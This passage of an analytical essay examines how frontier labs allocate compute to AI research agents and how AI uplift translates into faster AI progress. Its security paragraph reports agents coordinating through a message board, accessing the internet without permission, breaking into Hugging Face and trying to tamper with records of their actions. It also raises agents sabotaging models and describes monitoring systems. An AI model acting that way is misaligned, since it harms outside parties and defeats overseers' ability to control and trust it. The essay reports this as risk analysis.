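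Other tests with looser goals give similar results. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports on a benchmark of 25 research challenges in which agents get 12 hours on H100s and must devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five models fell short of the target. Epoch AI gave the best models work that its own staff do, including planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, though whether a research plan with that score is useful depends on what it is missing.

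Experiments in these tests are also cheap. At the $2.50 per GPU-hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume, a full TasteVal attempt uses $100 of computing and an InnovationEval attempt uses $7,500. At the same rate, a test on 10,000 GPUs for a week would cost $4.2 million. An agent that gets its results by trying forty variants couldn't do that if each one cost millions. It would have to predict which one is worth running, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had trouble managing even a few thousand dollars.

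Feedback is slower in a lab as well. Scoring a TasteVal submission usually takes less than ten minutes, and an agent whose experiments take an hour gets about forty chances to learn from its mistakes. Changes to pretraining may not show their full effect until post-training is over. If that took two weeks, the agent would get 26 chances in a year. Jaffe and Sherburn's problems can't show whether models learn enough from each result to do well when feedback is that slow.

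Finally, none of TasteVal's problems needs more than one H100, so a method that works only on small models would still get full marks. Anthropic ran into this problem with the safety method its agents found. Searching harder can make this worse, because an agent that tries 500 small variants will tend to pick one that was lucky or that suits small models in particular, and the lab finds out only when it pays for the larger run.

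## When a lab would hand large compute budgets to AI agents

A larger run uses chips that a lab could use for other work, so how far the lab lets agents direct its research depends on those other uses as well as on how good the agents are. A lab may let a mediocre agent use chips that would otherwise sit idle, but turn down a very good agent when researchers with better ideas are waiting for chips.

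### How much compute there is to divide

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives tentative totals for the five labs with the most compute. The totals are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match the peak speed of a lab's actual mix of chips.

| Lab | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | perhaps just under 2 million, a little less than half of what Google had running |
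| Anthropic | probably over 1 million |
| Meta's AI lab | probably fewer than OpenAI |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 |

The OpenAI figure is the best supported, because the company disclosed how much electrical power its data centers draw. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power to grow about that fast in 2026.

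Much less is public about how labs divide these totals. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that labs publish the division every two weeks, and gives a made-up example of a disclosure. In the example, research to make models more capable uses 64% of compute and serving customers uses 19%. Most of the rest is used for other research and for programs that watch for misuse, or is idle. If OpenAI had divided its compute this way at the end of 2025, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents would have gone to capabilities research.

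### Two costs of an AI researcher

An agent needs compute to run its own model and to run the experiments it chooses. The split depends on the job. An agent tracing a crash mostly reads logs, so nearly all of its compute goes to running the model. An agent comparing pretraining recipes might spend ten minutes planning experiments that then occupy a thousand chips for a day.

Running the agents has itself become expensive. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers now use up to $23,000 of coding-agent compute a day. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that would rent about 380 H100s around the clock. The $600 a day that OpenAI's median researcher was using in August would rent ten.

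Outsiders would find it hard to separate these two costs. Dean and Larsen want labs to log research jobs and internal inference separately, and to record which agent started each job. But they also count safety evaluations and the practice attempts models make during reinforcement learning as internal inference, so the total would overstate the cost of running the agents. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) suggest that governments consider requiring labs to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers.

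### What Anthropic's 12% counts

The closest published figure is Anthropic's estimate that AI-driven work used about 12% of its R&D compute between July 13 and July 20, 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* describes this as the share that went to AI-driven research and development, but other press coverage has interpreted the figure differently. Even if EconoTimes is right, the figure could cover the chips that ran the agents, the chips that ran their experiments, or both.

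"AI-driven" work can also include experiments that people chose. If a researcher designs an experiment for 1,000 GPUs and asks Claude to launch and monitor it, a log that records who started each job would list all 1,000 under Claude. Anthropic classed none of its research as fully autonomous in August, so people presumably set the goal or approved the result in nearly all of this work. The share of compute that agents used on their own judgement could be far below 12%.

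Claude led 26% of tasks in August, more than twice the 12% figure for compute. This is likely partly because many of the tasks people hand over, such as writing code or documentation, use hardly any compute. If AI-led tasks had used exactly 12% of the compute, they would have used about 40% as much per task, on average, as the other tasks.

The 12% could still be a large part of Anthropic's experiments. If final training used 60% of R&D compute and people directed all of it, the agents' 12% would be 30% of the compute left for experiments, slightly more than their share of tasks. The figure also covers only one week, and a big training run that started or finished that week would have changed it a lot.

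The agents' budget was already large in absolute terms. If R&D used half of one million H100-equivalents, the agents' 12% share would be 60,000, which would cost about $3.6 million a day at $2.50 per GPU-hour. According to IT之家, Anthropic warned that safety research, which took 6% of R&D compute that week, generally needs less computing power than frontier training, so its share of compute doesn't measure the total effort. The share of compute used for AI-driven work doesn't measure the total effort there either.

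### Could a lab run millions of AI researchers?

Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that the compute of a single frontier lab could support an AI workforce equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers. Frontier labs now employ thousands. The calculation is a single division. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, so the number of AI workers is the number of tokens a lab can generate in a day divided by the number needed for one researcher's day of work:

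10,000,000,000,000 tokens a day / 500,000 tokens per researcher-day = 20,000,000 researchers

The ten trillion tokens is an estimate for OpenAI alone. The figure of 500,000 tokens per researcher-day comes from RE-Bench, where models produced about that many tokens on attempts of up to eight hours. Chan, Winter and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction in this figure, which gives a range from 2 million to 200 million. They also assume that an expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

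The result depends mostly on that last assumption. Even with RE-Bench's automatic scoring, agents fell slightly short of human experts over eight hours. For work that agents can't do at all, no number of tokens equals a researcher's day. A November 2026 listing in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that none of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on real work tasks. A model that met this standard might need to be much larger or think for much longer, and either would shrink the workforce.

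OpenAI's spending figures allow a rough check on the running costs. Counting the top tenth of researchers at $7,000 a day and the next two fifths at $600 gives an average of at least $940 per researcher per day in mid-August. That paid for 3.1 agent-workdays, so each agent-workday cost at least $300 at the prices OpenAI charges customers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, which is about $137 million a day. If OpenAI spent all of that on agents at $300 each per day, it could run about 450,000 agents. If its own costs are a quarter of its prices, it could run 1.8 million.

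So "millions" is optimistic for the agents OpenAI was using this summer, and 20 million looks too high, since each would have to cost less than $7 a day. An agent-workday also isn't equivalent to a researcher's workday. But the estimate could quickly become realistic. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite evidence that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Labs seem to spend much of the saving on stronger models that work for longer, though, which improves the workforce without making it much bigger.

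The compute available for experiments would be a harder limit. If OpenAI had set aside half of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents for experiments at the end of 2025, 3,000 human researchers would have had about 280 chips each. Divided among two million AI researchers, the same chips would have given each less than half a chip, or about ten hours a day on one H100. At that rate, an AI researcher would need almost ten months to accumulate the 3,000 GPU-hours that Epoch AI gave each agent in its InnovationEval test. These figures don't subtract the chips needed to run the two million agents or serve customers.

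According to the Epoch AI listing, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. Computing power per potential agent therefore fell by more than 40%.

A lab would stop adding agents long before it reached this point. A simple model gives some idea of where. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Let *m* be the amount of labour the lab would get if it spent all its research compute on running agents, as a multiple of the labour its people provide. If agents and people are interchangeable, the formula implies that the best share of research compute to spend on running agents is:

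best share = 0.55 − 0.45 / *m*

When *m* is below about 0.8, the lab should run no agents, because its compute is better spent on experiments. The best share of compute to give agents is 10% at *m* = 1 and about 50% at *m* = 10. It never passes 55%, however large *m* becomes, because the agents need compute to run their experiments.

If a lab could run millions of top researchers, *m* would be in the hundreds or thousands and the lab should be spending about half its research compute on them. Anthropic's 12% is far below that, even if all of it went on running agents. The more likely explanation is that an agent is still a poor replacement for a researcher in the most important parts of the work, while the formula treats the two as interchangeable. Another possibility is that Anthropic is slow to adjust. Chan, Winter and colleagues acknowledge that extra researchers may duplicate each other's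 work, and that a huge number of mediocre ones may not be able to replace one genius.

### Who should get the next unit of compute

Whether agents should choose the experiments is a separate decision from whether to run agents at all, since they can do nearly all the work on an experiment that a person chose. A lab that wants the most progress from its chips should let agents choose how to use the next unit of compute when:

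expected gain from the agents' choice − supervision − expected loss from risk > expected gain from the best remaining human choice

The compute given to agents has to cover running them as well as their experiments. Supervising them also takes people's time, and the loss is mostly the value of what those people would otherwise have done. The risks include security breaches and acting on a false result. If people kept control of the compute, its best use might be an experiment of their own, but it could also be selling the compute to customers.

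Suppose a lab hands out compute in blocks of 10,000 GPU-hours, each worth about $25,000. Its researchers have 40 ideas that need one block each. The best idea is worth 10 points of expected progress, and each one after it is worth 0.2 points less than the one before. If agents choose how to use a block, the expected gain is 5 points. Subtracting 1 point for supervision and half a point for risk leaves 3.5.

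If the lab has only 20 blocks, people have more ideas than compute. The twentieth idea is worth 6.2 points, so people should choose how to use every block. To get even one block, the agents would need an expected gain above 7.7 points before costs, which would mean beating all but the best 12 human ideas.

Now suppose the lab gets four times as many chips and nothing else changes. It has 80 blocks of compute and the same 40 human ideas. Only 33 of those ideas are worth more than the 3.5 points the agents would gain from a block, so the agents should get the other 47 blocks, or 59% of the compute. This is because the lab has run out of human ideas that would gain more, not because the agents have improved.

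But 47 blocks are a lot to supervise. If supervision took 1 point off the value of each of the first 20 blocks and 3 points off each later one, because people had to drop more valuable work to keep up, the later blocks would be worth only 1.5 points each. All 40 human ideas would then be worth running, and the agents would get 40 blocks. Those blocks would have gone unused without agents, so even badly supervised agents add some value in this example.

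Human attention is also easier to justify for larger experiments. Suppose a researcher's time costs the lab $250 an hour. An hour spent thinking about a test that needs $25 of computing costs ten times as much as the test, so the lab might as well let an agent run it. A full week of the researcher's time would add only about 0.2% to the cost of a $4.2 million run. People are therefore likely to keep control of the big runs well after they have stopped looking at the small ones, and agents could be choosing most of a lab's experiments while directing a small part of its compute.

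It is unclear which of the two cases describes the frontier labs. They are short of chips. Epoch AI reports that the price of a GPU-hour rose about 30% this year, and that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for one data center that xAI built and part of another. But people's attention is also running short, as Wilmers and colleagues found at Anthropic.

Fourfold growth in compute every year should push labs toward the second case, since no lab can quadruple its number of good researchers every year. But frontier training runs have been growing about as fast. If the experiments needed to prepare for them grow too, a lab with four times the chips can run only about as many experiments as before, and its researchers can still choose them all. Agents would then get large budgets only if they had better ideas than the researchers. Labs are probably in the first case for large experiments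 and already in the second for small ones.

### What keeps the agents' budgets small

Weak research taste matters more as experiments get more expensive, because an agent can no longer make up for it by trying every idea.

When agents' reports are unreliable, the lab uses compute beyond the agents' own budget to check them. Suppose that checking a promising result at a larger scale takes 20 times as much compute as the original test. If half the gains that agents report are real, the lab uses 40 times the compute of an original test to confirm each real gain, and if only one in ten is real, it uses 200 times. A lab may save compute by giving agents fewer experiments rather than checking so many false results.

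Agents' reliability also varies a lot by type of work. Udinmwen reports from OpenAI's November data that agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. They finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. OpenAI would have reason to let agents monitor training runs well before it let them rewrite the software that serves its models. Monitoring can also involve a lot of compute. If an agent is allowed to stop and restart a job on 10,000 GPUs, missing a fault for an hour wastes $25,000.

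Agents also raise security worries, and the possible loss depends little on how many GPU-hours they use. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI had about 1,200 internal agents working on separate cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to get private information and tried to tamper with records of their actions. Research agents may also need access to training code and data. Chan, Winter and colleagues worry that misaligned agents, which have aims their developers did not intend, could sabotage the models they help build.

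Agents running on ten chips with an open internet connection could therefore be more dangerous than agents running on 10,000 chips in a sealed cluster. A lab that took this risk seriously would limit both what agents can access and how much compute they get. However, agents cut off from the rest of the lab's systems are less useful.

Monitoring can let people supervise agents while reviewing very few of their actions. According to IT之家, Anthropic's live monitoring system blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. Another system, which reviews actions afterward, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people look at roughly the 50 most serious. But these systems are meant to detect dangerous behaviour, not honest mistakes such as misreading a noisy experiment, so someone still has to check whether the research is right.

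Research has to be worth more to a lab than the profit it could make by using the same chips to serve customers. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and a company growing that fast can sell a great deal of inference. If the chips in one of the blocks above could bring in $60,000 of profit, an agent's experiments on them have to be worth more than $60,000. Research brings returns later and less certainly than a sale, but a lab that neglects it will soon have an older model than its competitors. Revenue also pays for more chips, so serving customers now can enlarge the agents' compute budget next year.

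A lab might also limit its agents on purpose. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has discussed capping the share of compute available to AI research agents, as one way to control the pace of AI development. Under a cap, some experiments that pass the test above would not get compute. OpenAI has written that it should not necessarily pursue rapid recursive self-improvement.

### How quickly research compute can move

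A lab that decided to give agents more compute could probably do it within weeks. The best evidence is OpenAI's data on the restrictions it placed on some of its model development in July and August 2026. The number of GPUs used for one class of models fell by 59.2%, and increases elsewhere offset about 85% of that drop.

If that class had started with 1,000 GPUs, it would have lost 592 and other projects would have gained about 503. Total use would have dropped by only 89 GPUs, or 9% of the class's original number.

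OpenAI evidently had other work ready for most of those chips. This suggests that its researchers had more ideas than compute that summer, in which case agents would have had to outcompete human projects already waiting to get a larger budget. But idle chips cost nearly as much as busy ones, so managers may have filled them with whatever work was available. The data show where the GPUs went but not how useful the new work was. If the replacement projects were mostly marginal, OpenAI was closer to having more compute than good human ideas.

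People made these transfers, moving chips to other projects that the company already had staff for. Giving the chips to agents would require extra monitoring and permissions, but no new researchers. A lab could also start agents on small experiments and raise their compute limit as results came in, without announcing it.

The same flexibility makes restrictions hard to design. A rule that limits compute for one kind of model may mostly push the chips into other research, which is one reason Dean and Larsen want labs to account for all their compute. Anthropic, as quoted by Wheatley, calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", though the total is easier to verify than how it is divided. An auditor can count chips, but has to read the logs to find out whether a person or an agent decided what to run on them.

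## How faster researchers turn into faster AI progress

Giving AI agents a quarter of a lab's tasks and an eighth of its research chips speeds up AI progress only if the lab's people get more useful work done in a week and that extra work leads to better models. Estimates of the effect on people's work, from trials and surveys, range from a slight slowdown to a 12x gain. Forecasters convert that effect into a pace of AI progress with a production function, an economist's formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. On middling assumptions, researchers have to work six or seven times faster before the pace of progress doubles.

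### Trials with and without AI

Uplift is the factor by which AI help speeds up a person's or team's work. The cleanest way to measure it is a randomised trial, and METR (2026) has run two with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR allowed AI on a random subset of the tasks and banned it on the rest, and the developers recorded how long each task took.

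In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), an uplift of about 0.84x. Kwa points out that the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. Their tools are long out of date, but the gap between their estimate and the measured times is still a reason to be wary of surveys.

The second trial began in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI cut the returning developers' task times by 18% and the new developers' by 4%. Uplift is the time without AI divided by the time with it:

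returning developers: 1 / 0.82 = 1.22x

new developers: 1 / 0.96 = 1.04x

Both confidence intervals stretch as far as a 9% slowdown, so the raw figures are compatible with AI having no effect at all.

These estimates are probably too low because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two.

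Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. With AI, the ten tasks take 70 hours instead of 100, an uplift of 1.43x. If the developer keeps three of the four tasks with 60% savings out of the trial, the remaining seven take 58 hours instead of 70, and the trial measures an uplift of only 1.21x.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers. Using values that deliberately lean towards high speed-ups, it still estimates a modest speed-up of about 20%, but reweighting can't recover much about enthusiasts who never signed up. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the trial method as now unreliable, partly because developers run several agents at once and can't easily say how long any one task took. The trial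 is also weak evidence about speed-ups at a frontier lab in late 2026, where staff have better models and far larger inference budgets.

Records of people working with agents are a cheaper source of evidence. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI, and the author compared this with the time people spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x.

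Those factors apply only to the tasks people gave to Claude Code. If tasks that AI speeds up fivefold used to fill 40% of someone's week, and everything else takes as long as before, the whole week's work goes only about 1.5 times faster. The comparison also assumes that someone would have done each task by hand.

Wilmers and colleagues followed the same Anthropic employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This avoids comparing keen users with reluctant ones, who may differ in other ways. But people could adopt a tool when they begin a project that suits it, and higher output doesn't necessarily mean more research.

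### What lab staff report

Anthropic has published surveys of its own staff alongside the release of some of its models. According to Kwa, the median answer in March 2026 was that AI had raised their output 4x, and the figure appeared in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that by the autumn, staff were informally reporting about 12x from internal models. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on its assessment of Anthropic.

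METR (2026) notes that the early surveys, for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, had fewer than 20 respondents each, while the Mythos figures came from a Slack poll of 130 people. In a review of the risk report that relied on the Opus 4.6 survey, METR (2026) criticised the survey's question framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk in question was very low.

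The main problem, which a larger sample would not fix, is that people find it hard to say what they would have done without AI. They tend to think about how long their current tasks would take by hand. A researcher might spend 35 hours of the week on experiments, as before, and five hours with an agent making dashboards that would have taken 85 hours by hand. Without AI, that week's work would have taken 120 hours, so the researcher reports a 3x speed-up. But nobody would have spent 85 hours on those dashboards, and they may add only a tenth to the value of the week.

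METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 to try to separate gains in speed from gains in value. The median speed-up was 3x, while the medians on three differently worded questions about value fell between 1.4x and 2x. METR suspects that Anthropic's respondents had speed in mind. If so, and if their ratio of value to speed was the same, 4x would mean a gain in value of roughly 1.9x to 2.7x, and 12x would mean 5.6x to 8x.

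Even the answers about value may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see the public output of two, and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and nobody knows whether frontier researchers gain more from AI than the academics, founders and engineers who answered.

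"4x more productive" can also mean several things. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research prefers to compare AI's help with having everyone work faster, in meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. This measure is called *serial labour acceleration*. Having four times as many employees helps much less than having everyone work four times faster, since employees have to coordinate and can't do one another's thinking. Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that the serial acceleration at Anthropic was about 1.55x when its survey result was 4x.

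Cotra illustrates the difference by imagining a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. She thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have got a similar speed-up by hiring more people, however many it hired. Serial acceleration is the kind of uplift to use in the formulas below, but no lab has published a careful survey of it.

### What eight times as much code implies

Counts of code offer a check that doesn't depend on anyone's imagination. Kwa asks what the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer at Anthropic would mean if each line were worth as much as before and AI helped with nothing except code. He uses a Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power. The power for code is the share of time that researchers used to spend on it, which he takes to be half:

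researcher uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.83x

The result hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers would spend only 17% of their day coding, so AI would have to make coding about 23 times faster for them to produce eight times the code. Their overall uplift would be 2.75x. If it substitutes very well, they would spend 95% of the day coding, AI would have to make coding only 4.2 times faster, and the uplift would be 3.07x. Assuming that AI helps less with high-stakes code gives an uplift between 2.3x and 2.7x. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5x.

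The assumption about the value of each line is harder to defend. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, suggested that AI's code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might be worth very little, which would leave around 2.5 times as much useful code. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of 1.6x, almost the same as Greenblatt's guess. The 2.83x estimate could also be too low. If AI made the rest of the job just 1.3 times faster, it would rise to 3.22x.

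Anthropic's uplift in the first half of 2026 therefore seems more likely to have been between 1.5x and 3x than the 4x its staff reported. The true figure has presumably risen since, but there is no public code count for the autumn to compare with the 12x.

### From labour to progress

Greenblatt's formula for software progress, which combines labour with compute, is also a Cobb-Douglas function. Its general form is:

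*m* = *L*^*a* × *C*^(1 − *a*)

*L* is the labour speed-up, *C* is experiment compute relative to what the lab would have had anyway, and *m* is how many times faster software improves. The exponent *a* measures how much labour matters relative to compute. If *a* is 0.5, quadrupling the researchers' speed doubles the pace of software progress when experiment compute is unchanged.

Software is only part of AI progress, because labs also train on more compute each year. If *s* is the share of normal progress that comes from software, and training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, then:

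overall speed-up = *s* × *m* + (1 − *s*)

Suppose a lab's training compute normally grows 2.5x in a year and its software improves 4x, so that effective compute grows tenfold. These gains multiply, so their shares have to be measured in logarithms, and software's share comes to about 0.6. Doubling the pace of progress means growing effective compute a hundredfold in a year. Training compute still supplies 2.5x, so software has to supply 40x. That is as much as the lab would normally find in about 2.7 years. The formula gives the same answer:

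*m* = (2 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 2.67

If experiment compute hasn't changed, *C* is 1 and the labour speed-up follows from the exponent:

*L* = 2.67^(1/0.5) = 7.1

*L* = 2.67^(1/0.55) = 5.9

The table uses *a* = 0.5 and the same software share to convert other labour speed-ups.

| Labour speed-up | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 1.22x | 1.13x |
| 3x | 1.73x | 1.44x |
| 7x | 2.65x | 1.99x |
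| 12x | 3.46x | 2.48x |
| 100x | 10x | 6.4x |

An uplift of 1.5x to 3x would have sped up progress by 13% to 44%, which an outsider could easily miss. Todd similarly concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to explain how good Mythos Preview was.

Holding *C* at 1 isolates what AI contributes, but labs keep buying chips. If a lab doubled its experiment compute relative to its earlier plans, it would need a labour speed-up of about 3.6x, rather than 7.1x, to double overall progress. In a more extreme case from Kwa, which uses an exponent of 0.55, experiment compute rises eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.5x. Software research would then run 5.1 times faster, although AI alone would only have doubled its speed. A safety rule that counted only AI's contribution would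 ignore more than half of that increase.

### Why estimates of the doubling point differ

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must take stronger precautions, includes a doubling of progress as one of its thresholds. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a doubling takes about 8x uplift, according to Redwood Research.

| Source | Labour speed-up for a doubling | Main assumption |
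|---|---|---|
| Kwa | 3.5x | Doubles software progress only |
| Redwood Research | 5.3x | Software is two thirds of overall progress; *a* = 0.55 |
| AI Futures Project | about 8x | A fuller model with somewhat different constants |
| Cotra | about 10x | *a* is about 0.5, and ideas have become harder to find |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | about 40x | Unpublished method, scaled up from a staff survey |

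Kwa and Greenblatt don't really disagree. Kwa used Greenblatt's exponent but solved for *m* = 2, a doubling of the pace of software progress. If software accounts for two thirds of AI progress, that raises the overall pace by only 1.67x. Doubling the overall pace requires *m* = 2.5, which gives the 5.3x figure.

The exponent affects the requirement far more than the software share does. Greenblatt considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too. If software still accounts for two thirds of progress, an exponent of 0.7 lowers the requirement to 3.7x, while 0.3 raises it to 21x. An exponent of about 0.44 would give the AI Futures Project's 8x. Nobody has measured the exponent inside a frontier lab, so the range from 5x to 8x is based more on judgement than on data.

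Cotra begins the same way, estimating that compute multipliers have to arrive perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. This corresponds to a software share of between a half and two thirds. She widens the range to 2x to 3x because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain. She treats labour and compute as about equally important, so she squares this range to get a labour speed-up of 4x to 9x.

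She then accounts for diminishing returns, which the simpler estimates leave out. A lab that finds improvements faster also uses up the easy ones faster, and each new improvement takes more work. In the past, hiring and new chips made up for this. But a lab that has doubled its pace of progress needs its research effort to grow faster than before, while its human workforce keeps growing at about the old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to maintain the new pace.

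This can add up quickly. In an invented example, a lab normally doubles its software efficiency twice a year, and AI raises that to 5.3 times a year. After six months it has made 2.7 doublings instead of one. If each extra doubling makes the next one 10% harder, the lab now needs 17% more research effort to maintain its speed. With *a* at 0.5, that takes 37% more labour, so the required labour multiplier rises from 7.1x at the start to 9.8x.

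Cotra's rough estimate is about 10x, and she stresses that it could be substantially more or less. She finds it encouraging that staff report about 12x, but the agreement shouldn't count for much. The same kind of informal report gave 4x in the spring, when most other evidence suggested a lower figure, and discounting 12x for the difference between speed and value gives a range of at most 8x. An 8x uplift would still be very large, and above the 6x or 7x that doubles progress before ideas get harder.

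Anthropic's old figure is the outlier. In its April system card, Anthropic said that doubling the pace of progress would need uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". Its survey had just found 4x, which implies a requirement of about 40x. With Greenblatt's software share, that requirement implies an exponent of about 0.25, so even a tenfold labour speed-up would make software progress only 1.8 times as fast. Greenblatt was very sceptical, and suggested that Anthropic might only have meant that its survey would show 40x by the time progress doubled.

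Later events have made even that reading look wrong. In November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the doubling threshold, while staff were reporting about 12x rather than 40x. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, which was also too low if METR is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. His guess of 1.55x for labour implies 1.18x for progress, so the mistake is more likely in his estimate of how fast uplift would grow than in the formula.

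### Whether labour can replace compute

In a Cobb-Douglas function, enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. With *a* at 0.5 and experiment compute fixed, a 100x labour speed-up gives 10x software progress, and a 10,000x speed-up gives 100x. Researchers at Epoch AI have questioned whether real research works this way. Many promising ideas fail when someone trains a model with them, and faster thinking doesn't shorten the training runs. Past some point, extra researchers would mostly be waiting for results.

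A more general function allows for this, and Kwa uses it for code and other work:

*m* = (*a* × *L*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*) × *C*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

The number *ρ* depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can stand in for the other. At an elasticity of 1, the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. Below 1, software progress has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise. The results below are for *a* = 0.5, with fixed experiment compute and software accounting for 0.6 of progress.

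| Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible software speed-up | Labour speed-up that doubles overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No limit | 7x |
| 0.8 | 16x | 10x |
| 0.7 | 5x | 15x |
| 0.5 | 2x | Impossible |

Small differences in the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips matter a lot at large speed-ups, but they are hard to estimate from past data. When researchers work twice as fast, software progress speeds up 1.41x at an elasticity of 1 and 1.33x at an elasticity of 0.5, and no lab measures its progress precisely enough to tell those apart. When researchers work 100 times as fast, progress speeds up 10x at an elasticity of 1 and just under 2x at 0.5. Kwa's analysis suggests an elasticity of at least 0.5 between coding and a researcher's other work, but that estimate doesn't carry over to people and chips.

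*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) accepts that limited compute would slow progress, but argues that a fixed stock of chips could support more and faster experiments over time. Better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, and the paper argues that automated researchers would keep finding such algorithms. In the formula, these efficiency gains raise *C* without new hardware. At an elasticity of 0.5, software that doubled the experiments each chip could support would raise the ceiling from 2x to 4x.

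How far this works depends on how large the experiments have to be. If a lab can learn what it needs from models of a fixed capability, every compute multiplier reduces the compute needed to train those models, so the lab can run more experiments. But a method that works on small models may fail on large ones. If the lab has to test ideas at, say, a hundredth of the compute of its largest run, a compute multiplier makes the test models better, but each test still uses as much compute as before, so the lab can't run more tests with the same chips and the same largest run.

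Better researchers can also get more out of each experiment by choosing tests more likely to settle the question or stopping hopeless runs early. Claude Opus 5.5 did this in TasteVal's small experiments, but the agents in InnovationEval kept repeating nearly identical training runs.

The Cobb-Douglas version is probably good enough for labour speed-ups up to about 10x, and Greenblatt trusts it only for increases below roughly 30x. It is much less reliable for a lab with the equivalent of millions of researchers, where the result depends almost entirely on the elasticity. Eth and Davidson argue that such a workforce would arrive soon after AI could fully automate the research, so their conclusion depends on this uncertain part of the curve.

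If AI has doubled the pace at Anthropic, that counts against the most pessimistic row of the table, in which fixed experiment compute and an elasticity of 0.5 limit overall progress to 1.6 times its earlier pace. But METR's range for the speed-up starts at 1.3x, which is below that limit, and Anthropic's compute did not stay fixed. Tadepalli argues that faster researchers give a lab good reason to buy more research compute, and estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the added compute is counted.

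## Whether AI progress has already sped up

Anthropic's models probably improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the previous year and a half. METR published the main evidence in November, after getting what it called unprecedented access to the company's data. There is fairly strong evidence that progress sped up but weaker evidence about why, and it covers only Anthropic. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress.

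### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From mid-August until October 29, 2026, METR had a team at Anthropic equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmark scores (including those of unreleased models), training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. Donations fund it, though it accepts access and free model use from the companies it works with, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

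*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models. METR therefore had to rely on company records for these models' scores. METR controlled its own conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything non-public and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so and to list the important evidence it could not discuss.

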